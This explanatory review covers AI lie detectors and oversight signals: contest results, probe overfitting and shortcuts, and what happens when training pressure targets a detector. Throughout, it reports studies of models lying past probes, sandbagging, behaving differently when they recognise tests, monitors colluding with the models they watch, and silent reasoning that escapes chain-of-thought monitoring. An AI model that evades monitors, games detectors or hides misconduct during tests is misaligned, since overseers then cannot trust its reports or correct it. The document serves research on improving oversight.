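In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The research group EleutherAI held first place for most of the month and published an account before the final results on hidden test data were released. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. One track allowed only conversation with the suspect model and help from a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The other also allowed access to activations and output probabilities.

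The organisers supplied baselines for two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table averages the AUROC over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model judging the conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Suspect model judging itself | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe averaged over the reply | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
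| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's detector, conversation only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's detector, with internal access | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI's detector relies mainly on checking facts. The trusted model first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites that reply as a list of plain claims. Finally, it chooses between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time.

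With internal access, EleutherAI added two signals. The first was an output readout that required no training. EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own conversation as though another model had written it, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". This readout counted for half the combined score. The second was a linear probe, used only when the conversation included tool calls and the judge found no claim to check. The mean AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.945. Most of that gain probably came from the readout, since the probe applied to so few cases, but EleutherAI did not report the two signals' effects separately.

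EleutherAI restricted the probe because its probes were unreliable on new data. All five linear probes in a later test performed significantly below chance on at least one set of lies, where they gave honest replies higher scores than deceptive ones.

### Why the judges did so well

In all three studies, detectors trained on some lies did poorly on others, whether they used activations or output probabilities. A capable model reading text did best in all three, but for a different reason in each. In Cooney and colleagues' test, the reasoning revealed the lie. In Hopkins and colleagues' test, the judge could read the conversation in which the pressure arose. In the contest, most of the lies in the practice data were false statements about the world, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country.

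EleutherAI tested how well a judge can detect lies using knowledge it shares with the model it is judging. They collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply is a lie in the first group and honest in the second. Three judges told the groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so whether one model can answer a question is a good guide to whether another can.

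This may also explain why GPT-5.5 Pro did so badly at detecting Llama 3.3's prompted lies, although it could surely answer most of the trivia questions. Cooney and colleagues asked it for near certainty that the model was lying, and a wrong answer without any reasoning could be an honest mistake. EleutherAI told its judge to treat a reply with even one confident false claim as deceptive. That rule works when the test set contains few honest mistakes, but in ordinary use it would flag every confident error the suspect model makes.

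When a model lies about its own goals, a judge can't check the lie against facts, and it has little other evidence if the model doesn't write down its reasoning. The closest test of this case is on Cooney and colleagues' trained models, where the best of the three other detectors, none of which scores the written reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues, however, report that probes catch deception that models don't put into words. Their probes read six layers instead of one, which is one of the improvements Cooney and colleagues recommend.

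## Overfitting by the overseer

Many of the detectors in those comparisons worked well on the kind of data used to build them and poorly on other kinds. A probe can fail this way because it has memorised its training examples, or because it has learned something that merely correlates with the label in the available data. Output readouts have no weights to train, but the overseer still chooses what to read, and those choices can also overfit the data.

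### Two hundred examples and 5,000 dimensions

Three points on a flat sheet of paper that don't lie on one line can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and for each way some straight line separates the positives from the negatives. This isn't true of four points at the corners of a square, because no straight line separates the two groups when one diagonal pair is positive and the other is negative. In more dimensions, a linear rule can separate more points however they are labelled.

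Suppose an overseer has 200 labelled texts and a model whose activations have 5,000 entries. A linear probe fits every label exactly if it solves

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1 to 200

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The unknowns are the 5,000 weights and the constant b. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, 200 equations with 5,001 unknowns have infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to label the texts, or about 10⁶⁰, and the probe can fit all of them, including labels from coin flips. Perfect accuracy on the training examples therefore tells the overseer nothing.

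Collecting more examples reduces this problem only slowly. A probe can still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings of about 10,000 examples, twice its number of parameters, and few safety datasets are that large. Penalties on large weights make a probe less flexible than its parameter count suggests.

Memorised labels are easy to detect because they don't help a probe classify examples it has never seen. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images, and trained probes on some of them. On the examples left out of training, the probes averaged 48% to 49% accuracy, about chance. When the labels instead recorded whether the model had received the real image, probes on the same activations reached at least 99%.

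Random labels can also test whether a probe is too flexible. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences by memorising words, since many of the same words recur. A good probe should do well on the real task but badly on the random labels.

### Shortcuts that survive the test set

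A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't expose a shortcut that works in both. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, for example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (inferring the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning in held-out questions with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the benchmark.

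Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that a linear rule could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three types. They conclude that the probe had detected only format, but the experiment can't establish this because each type of reasoning corresponds to exactly one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the type. The result shows only that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning.

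*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in seven open models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. Badly placed thresholds could explain part of this drop.

Their next experiment provides stronger evidence that the probes rely on a shortcut. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%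 accuracy on the original task.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of such probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were missing. This is far worse than guessing, so reversing the probes' scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned.

A probe can also learn a shortcut even when the activations contain a better signal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.87 on three other deception datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. They then took the 100 directions along which the original training activations varied most, and used labelled examples from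 each new dataset to choose 8 to 15 of them. Training a probe on the original role-plays with only the chosen directions raised the AUROC on reports about insider trading from 0.71 to 0.93. Keeping the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help.

### Revealing text, situations and model identity

A probe for a behaviour may depend on text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out revealing text, such as the system prompt or the chain of thought, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

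The researchers also trained model organisms that never put the behaviour into words. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging on these models, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. This second comparison is less clear because the extra training may also have changed how the models represent the behaviour. A probe that relies on revealing text can still be useful, since careless misbehaviour often leaves such text, but an overseer could find that text without access to the activations.

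In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can predict a model's action before the model takes it. They forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its replies with unsafe text and trained probes on the activation at the last forced token. The probes classified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

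Even the 0.801 may partly come from recognising the situation. Suppose a model continues unsafe text in 90% of cases in one domain and 30% in another, with equal numbers of cases from each. A probe that detected only the domain would predict the model's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.81, although it couldn't distinguish between cases within a domain. It would be useless in a third domain. When Fomin and colleagues trained on one domain and tested on another, five of the six combinations gave no gain.

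They also found a direction in the activations of a Qwen coding model that separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. But the score along this direction never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model went on to produce unsafe text, so it did not predict what the model would do.

Another kind of detector relied even more clearly on which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained sandbagging detectors on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. They could also distinguish two sets of honest answers if different models had written them. These detectors didn't use the suspect model's activations, but a probe can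 make the same error if its positive and negative examples come from different models.

Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with a trusted model that rates how suspicious an answer looks. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66). *Same Question, Different Lies* describes a better method, which asks the same question in several ways and looks for inconsistencies. It caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%, so sandbagging can leave traces in the text that the first detectors missed.

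### Nine tasks with probes, word counts and GPT-5.2

To find out whether activations reveal more than the text does, researchers have to test activation-based and text-based methods on the same cases and remove obvious shortcuts. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for this purpose in 2026. Eight use chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, and one uses conversations with Gemma 3 27B.

They tested linear, attention and sparse autoencoder probes on most of the tasks. They compared the probes with two baselines that used only the text, not the activations. One was GPT-5.2, and the other was a logistic regression on word counts weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in most texts.

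Many labels came from repeated runs. For example, a partial chain of thought was labeled as about to end only if the model stopped soon afterwards in at least 45 of 50 continuations. In several tasks, the researchers matched long positive examples with long negative ones so that methods could not succeed by measuring length.

For seven of the tasks, the main score is the share of positives caught multiplied by the share of negatives passed. Guessing at random gives 0.25, and always answering yes gives 0. The table summarises the out-of-distribution results, where the training or tuning data differed in kind from the test data.

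| Task | Result out of distribution |
|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes had AUROCs above 0.90; GPT-5.2 scored below chance |
| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself? | Linear and autoencoder probes had the highest scores |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence Qwen reports later? | All methods were near chance or below |
| Did Qwen agree only because the user stated a preference? | Word counts lost least; probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance |
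| Did Qwen follow a hint from a "Stanford professor"? | The attention probe did best, with 0.67 |
| Is this answer unusual for Qwen? | Most methods barely exceeded chance |
| Is this chain of thought unusually long or short? | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe did well |
| How uncertain is Qwen about its answer at this point? | All methods did worse than always predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences does the answer depend on? | None of the methods tried was particularly good |

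On average, the trained methods did slightly better than GPT-5.2, and word counts and attention probes were both significantly above chance. Seven tasks are too few for a reliable ranking, and Ivanova and colleagues point out that the trained methods had many more labelled examples.

When word counts do as well as an attention probe, the probe's success isn't evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text. Both methods may be using the wording, and the word counter is simpler and needs no access to the model. On the first task, word counts clearly outperformed GPT-5.2, although both methods had only the text. The text therefore contained signs that Qwen was about to stop, which GPT-5.2 didn't recognise. The word counter could learn Qwen's habits from 46,160 training examples.

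However, two methods can have similar scores on familiar data while using different evidence. On the task with the professor's hint, word counts scored 0.65 and the attention probe 0.60 in distribution. On questions about everyday physical tasks, word counts fell to 0.40 while the probe rose to 0.67. The activations seem to contain a signal of hint-following that is less tied to topic than the words are, though this test had only 20 questions.

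Poor thresholds account for some of the other differences. For each probe, the researchers tried 50 training settings and 99 thresholds and chose the best on validation data. In the self-deletion task, the validation sets contained only 32 and 52 conversations. The linear and autoencoder probes scored clearly higher than GPT-5.2, but the AUROCs were similar. This suggests that the methods ranked the conversations about equally well and differed mainly in their thresholds.

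The entropy of Qwen's forced answers, an output readout, detected sycophantic agreement with an AUROC of 0.83, close to the best methods, because Qwen was usually less certain in the sycophantic cases. A method could therefore do well on this task by measuring uncertainty without detecting deference to the user.

### Choosing a phrase is also fitting

An output readout has no weights, so it can't memorise 200 labels. But the overseer can still overfit by choosing a phrase, a template around it, a position in the text and a threshold that favour the examples at hand. For instance, Aranguri's logit monitor used one phrase for Fortress and another for Petri.

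The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an overseer tries 50 phrases that are all equally good, with a true accuracy p of 70%, on n = 100 test cases. By chance, some phrases will look better than others, and the expected accuracy of the best-looking one is roughly

p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25. The square root is 4.6 percentage points, so the best phrase will appear about 80% accurate. With 1,000 test cases, the overestimate falls from 10 points to 3.

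The formula assumes that the phrases make independent errors, but some cases are hard for every phrase. If all 50 phrases share half the variance in their measured accuracy, the exaggeration on 100 cases is about 7 points. Trying each phrase with five templates at four positions gives 1,000 combinations but raises κ only to 3.24.

Trying several phrases is still worthwhile if some are truly better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of the apparent advantage is real. With independent errors, the real share is

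s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true accuracies and e is the measurement error. If s is 3 points and e is 4.6, the best-looking of the 50 phrases will appear about 12 points better than average, and a little under 4 of those points will be real.

A phrase search can overfit, but much less than a probe can. With random labels on 200 balanced examples, the best of 50 phrases would be right about 58% of the time, while a probe with 5,000 weights could fit all 200 labels. Still, a gain of about 8 points over chance is large enough to reverse many published comparisons, where the methods often differ by only a few points.

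In experiments, the effect is about as large as the formulas predict. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better. When the models used 16 examples to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on new ones. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 alternatives to a prompt for detecting toxic comments with Gemma 3 12B. They measured accuracy on whichever identity group, such as a religion or gender, had the lowest accuracy. The best alternative raised this accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points they would expect by chance.

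An overseer can calculate the same chance baseline from existing predictions. Marchenko and Somov resampled the test cases 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's original gain, so that on average no prompt had an advantage. They then averaged the largest remaining gain in each sample to get the baseline. In a different task, detecting contradictions, the best prompt did exceed its baseline. Four prompts also had significant gains for the group that initially did worst, but none of those gains held up when they ran the prompts on two other models. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

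Small changes in wording can affect a readout. When Ivanova and colleagues compared five versions of a cue such as "So, the answer is:", the entropy readings had an average rank correlation of 0.62. They call this broadly robust, but one version could still easily do better on a small dataset by luck.

### A training-free signal with a shortcut

Larger test sets reduce the exaggeration that comes from choosing a phrase, but they don't remove shortcuts, which can affect readouts as well as probes. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every token of a prompt and calculated the entropy of each resulting distribution. In Llama and Qwen, entropy fell from one token to the next more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, but in Gemma it rose more often in harmful prompts.

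The method requires no training, but the researchers used data to set the direction for each model. They also calculated about 40 features per prompt and reported results from a layer about 69% of the way through the model because it did best on average. The table shows the mean AUROC of the share of steps in the expected direction. The ordinary prompts come from two collections of harmless requests, and the lookalikes are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

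| Model | Harmful vs ordinary prompts | Harmful vs harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The choice of features can't explain so large a drop. With 40 features and two directions, there are 80 possible scores. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the best of 80 useless scores would reach an AUROC of only about 0.60 by chance. The signal was real but reflected how the prompts were built. All three results on the lookalikes are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones.

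Nikolenko and colleagues also conclude that the signal reflects structure rather than harmfulness. They argue that the drop doesn't imply many false alarms in ordinary use, because most requests are routine. But an overseer most needs a detector for requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones, and the score did worse than guessing on those.

### Checks for a fitted signal

Matched pairs are the most direct check for a shortcut, because the two examples differ in the property of interest and share as much else as possible. *The Illusion of Intent* uses harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. Lin and colleagues recommend pairs from the same model, along with a comparison of two honest models, which a lie detector should not be able to tell apart. A pair rules out only the features it matches, so the overseer has to think of the likely shortcuts. Ivanova and colleagues found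 one while working on the professor's hint. When the hint could point to a wrong answer, monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right, so the final version always points to the correct answer.

A text-only baseline can catch shortcuts that nobody thought of. It should be trained on the same examples as the probe and be as strong as possible. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a random-label test and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds its baseline from sequences of three to five characters, which can pick up formatting, parts of words and whole words. An overseer who measures the probability of a forced sentence could also measure that of an unrelated sentence of similar length. If the unrelated sentence's probability separates the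 cases equally well, the meaning of the chosen sentence probably isn't responsible for the separation.

The overseer should fix the phrase, layer, direction and threshold before looking at the test data. *TERM* (2026), which compares several entropy signals for detecting jailbreaks, sets each signal's direction and threshold on training data and then leaves them unchanged. Reporting the AUROC as well shows whether the ranking has failed on new data or only the threshold.

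Fresh examples also correct the bias from choosing a phrase. Hu and Tang found that when they scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples, the gain was no longer exaggerated on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. So 64 examples are too few to show whether a particular phrase is 3 points better than another.

Testing on new domains requires leaving whole datasets or types of scenario out of training, because a random split puts the same shortcuts in the training and test sets. Anthropic's fine-tuned lie detectors did well on familiar types of lie and much worse on new ones. Testing on one new domain isn't enough either, since Yoo and Skapars's original probe reached 0.87 on one dataset but only 0.61 on sandbagging.

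A domain also stops being new once its results influence the detector. Yoo and Skapars treat their probe's 0.93 as an upper bound because they used labelled examples from the new dataset to select its directions. They also had a language model select directions using only descriptions of the original training data. That probe reached 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. These scores are a more realistic estimate of what an overseer could achieve without labels from the new domain.

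## Training against the signal, and models with reason to hide

Fresh data and matched pairs can expose a badly fitted detector, but these checks rely on the model staying the same while the overseer works on the detector. That is a fair assumption when the overseer only measures a finished model. In that case, nothing has pushed the model towards responses that the detector scores wrongly, so any errors come from the detector and its data.

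The assumption fails once the signal affects which behaviour survives. A developer might reward responses that a probe rates as honest, or discard models that fail a check. Discarding alone is enough to break the assumption. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 10 of them sound and 90 with a hidden flaw, and a detector that catches 90% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms. Nineteen models pass, and nine of those are flawed. Running the same detector again will not find these nine, because they are the flawed models it misses.

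A model can also mislead an overseer without being trained against the signal. It has a reason to do so if it knows about the monitoring and pursues a goal the overseer would block.

### What would make each signal mislead

The probability of a forced sentence measures how likely the model is to write it, and training can't make that measurement wrong. Inferring a belief from the probability can still fail, because a model may believe something that it is unlikely to write. Suppose training makes a model ten times less likely to write "The user might be testing" on every prompt. A threshold set before this training will now miss most cases, but the AUROC doesn't change because the prompts still rank in the same order. If the probability falls more on prompts that the model recognises as tests than on other prompts, the ranking fails too.

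When an overseer asks a model about its own conduct, for example "Did you lie?", the difference between the Yes and No logits shows exactly how the model would answer. That answer is evidence of what the model did only as long as the model tends to report its conduct truthfully. Training that rewards reassuring answers can remove that tendency without changing the conduct.

A probe doesn't need an answer from the model because it relies on a correlation, found in labelled examples, between a pattern in the activations and the property of interest. Further training changes the activations, so the correlation may no longer hold, even if nobody was training against the probe. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that training can also produce models that evade a monitor built on activations.

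Rollouts record real conduct, but only under test conditions. If the model recognises a share r of the test runs, then

observed rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate in ordinary use)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs, recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises. The observed rate would be 0.05%. With 100,000 rollouts the standard error would be only 0.007 percentage points, so the overseer would have a very precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in tests, but it would be a twentieth of the rate in ordinary runs.

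### When the monitoring question is the trigger

Tillman and Mossing worry that when a language model monitors tasks too hard for people to check, training may give it an incentive to answer wrongly. The monitor might collude with the model it monitors and label unsafe outputs as safe, which seems most likely when the two share weights. The monitoring question itself could then trigger the collusion, because a model can detect from a question like "Does the passage contain violence?" that it is acting as the monitor.

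This would affect both the Yes–No readout and the prompted probe. A plain probe can't trigger collusion in this way, because the model never processes a monitoring question.

Tillman and Mossing don't think this is a problem yet, because their prompted probes detected GPT-4o's wrong answers well. They argue that a model should never knowingly give a false answer, so detecting one amounts to detecting misalignment in the model's own output. They also cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose prompted probes performed well when the question asked the model to admit its own misalignment.

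This is weak evidence, because a wrong answer to an obscure factual question is usually an honest mistake, and a model has little reason to cover for one. Tillman and Mossing note that the other study doesn't include models with a strong incentive to collude, and they call for model organisms of deceptive monitors.

An overseer could look for collusion by comparing the model's answers with a plain probe's scores on the same texts. It would be suspicious if the model answered No on texts that the probe scores high, but Villuri and colleagues found that ordinary miscalibration can produce the same pattern. Concealment becomes more plausible if the logit difference also fails to rank the cases. A plain probe gives no special protection against a model that always expects monitoring, because such a model needs no trigger.

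### Training with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether a developer can use a lie detector to train a model to be honest. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

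They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, with correct labels, and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labellers like lies unless the probe flags them. An undetected lie has a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R is the value. A labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 5%, but the formula gives 12%, as does FAR.AI's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025).)

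This set-up still rewards a lie that gets past the probe. If the probe catches a share t of lies and the model lies without regard to the probe, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the 1 for honesty only when t is below a third. So if the probe catches well over a third of ordinary lies and training still produces a habitual liar, the model has probably learned to tell the lies the probe misses.

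Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labellers' preferences scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In DPO, the model trains on the fixed pairs of answers without generating its own. The table shows three of the trained models.

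| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, an ordinary lie would have an average value of only 0.29. Yet the model lied almost all the time, and nearly all its answers scored below the probe's threshold. More generally, GRPO models lied less than 25% of the time when the probe caught over 80% of lies, and more than 85% of the time when it caught 60% to 70%. DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and none lied in more than 65% of its answers.

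The third factor is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, which was an honest version of the same model. GRPO maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 responses and the trained model always does. The divergence is then at least log 1,000, or 6.9. With β at 0.001 the penalty is only 0.007, which is tiny compared with the gain of 1 for replacing the truth with an undetected lie. With β at 0.5 it is 3.5, and the change no longer pays. When the probe caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the probe caught about 91%, β mattered much less.

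The 68% and 91% figures come from the same kind of probe at different thresholds, with false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% respectively. In this setting, a developer could therefore move out of the dangerous range by accepting ten times as many false alarms, each needing careful review. A lower threshold would also have caught some of the models that had learned to evade the probe, because many of their lies scored below the threshold used in training but well above honest answers.

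It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, though detectors also tend to improve with model size. A reward model with access to the true values generally led to more lying at the same detection rate, which suggests that better reward models make the method riskier. The detector scored each answer using the activations of the original model, which training didn't change, so the trained model could affect the score only through its wording. If the probe were on the model being trained, the activations would change as well.

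Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant data, training methods like DPO, strong regularization towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. The first condition is the hardest to meet. Probes at their working thresholds caught far fewer than 90% of the lies that Cooney and colleagues trained into their models.

### A probe that predicts well and trains badly

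Cundy and Gleave's labellers usually preferred the truth to a lie that the probe had detected. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested what happens when a probe is the only source of reward. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic puzzles that require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer.

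They first trained the model with the program's verdict as the reward. After this training, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.982 whether the next answer would be right, up from 0.912 before. So training on outcomes made correctness easier to read from the activations.

The probe was very useful as long as no model was trained against it. Choosing the one of 16 answers with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the cases with the highest probe scores, it was right 98% of the time.

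Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further, using the probe's score as the reward instead of the program's verdict. The table shows both during training.

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 52.5% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% |

Accuracy on separate puzzles fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, counting only the first answer in each response. In a second run, which started from the model before its training on outcomes, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3% by the same measure. Someone watching only the probe would have concluded that both models had become nearly perfect.

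Correct answers in the probe's training data tended to share a certain style of reasoning, and the probe learned the style along with the correctness. In the original model, a simple measure of that style had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every response showed the style, and the correlation was 0.03. The same kind of shortcut makes probes fail on new data, but here the training itself produced the data on which the shortcut fails.

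They also report that the probe's direction came to influence the model's answers, but this result may well be due to chance. Before this training, adding the direction to the activations changed accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. Afterwards, at one strength, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. With 97 cases per condition, that difference has a standard error of about 6 points, and at twice the strength accuracy was lower with the probe's direction than with a random one.

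Two milder uses of the probe neither ruined accuracy nor raised it significantly. In one, the reward was the program's verdict multiplied by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could never earn more than a tenth of the full reward. In the other, the model wrote eight responses to each puzzle and learned only from the four that the probe rated highest, while the program still set the reward. This selection reduced the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91, so some responses contained no answer at all. Choosing which responses the model learns from therefore creates training pressure even when the probe's score isn't part of the reward.

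Both methods need a program that can check the answers. There usually isn't one for honesty or hidden goals, where a developer would be most tempted to reward the probe's score directly.

The collapse need not happen with every probe in every kind of training. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by adding a probe for it to the score used to choose among sampled responses. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a very weak pull towards the starting model, with β at 0.001. Cundy and Gleave's models gave mostly undetected lies when β was below 0.05 and the probe caught about 70% of lies. The two studies' rewards are on different scales, so the β values are only roughly comparable, but a stronger pull might have delayed the collapse. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the probe as a reward only on the half-billion-parameter model. They also kept the same probe throughout, so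 the result doesn't show whether regular retraining on fresh labels would have helped.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

A developer can also use output probabilities as a reward, which requires neither a probe nor correct answers. Suppose training rewards every sampled answer a with log P(a), the model's own log-probability for it. The average reward is

Σ P(a) log P(a), summed over the possible answers

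This is the negative entropy. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches when the model gives one answer with probability 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Training can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers yes-or-no questions, giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. Its sampled answers are right 67% of the time. If training pushes the probability of every preferred answer close to 1, accuracy rises to 75%, but confidence rises to nearly 100%, so the calibration error goes from 0 to about 0.25. The confidence also no longer separates the easier questions from the harder ones. The developer could have gained the same accuracy without training by always choosing the more likely answer. Real training is messier, since learning from one question also changes the answers to others.

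Rewarding well-placed confidence works differently. If the model states a confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be

−(c − y)²

For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, stating 1 earns −0.25 on average and stating 0.75 earns −0.19. A model therefore earns the most on average by stating the true chance. But calculating this reward requires y, the correct outcome, so it is practical for arithmetic and for forecasts whose outcomes are now known. It doesn't help with questions about the model's own hidden conduct, because the overseer has no y. Rewarding a low probability of Yes after "Did you lie?" would only push the model toward denying that it lied, whether or not it had.

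### Reasoning that models do not write down

Signals can also weaken when nobody trains against them and the model isn't hiding anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of models before release that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers expected, according to the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

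One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student an estimated 6 minutes. These are the institute's figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

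*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that this ability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model before any training as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks the leading developers to publish both measures. If the link holds, developers' existing efforts to lower perplexity also make models better at reasoning silently.

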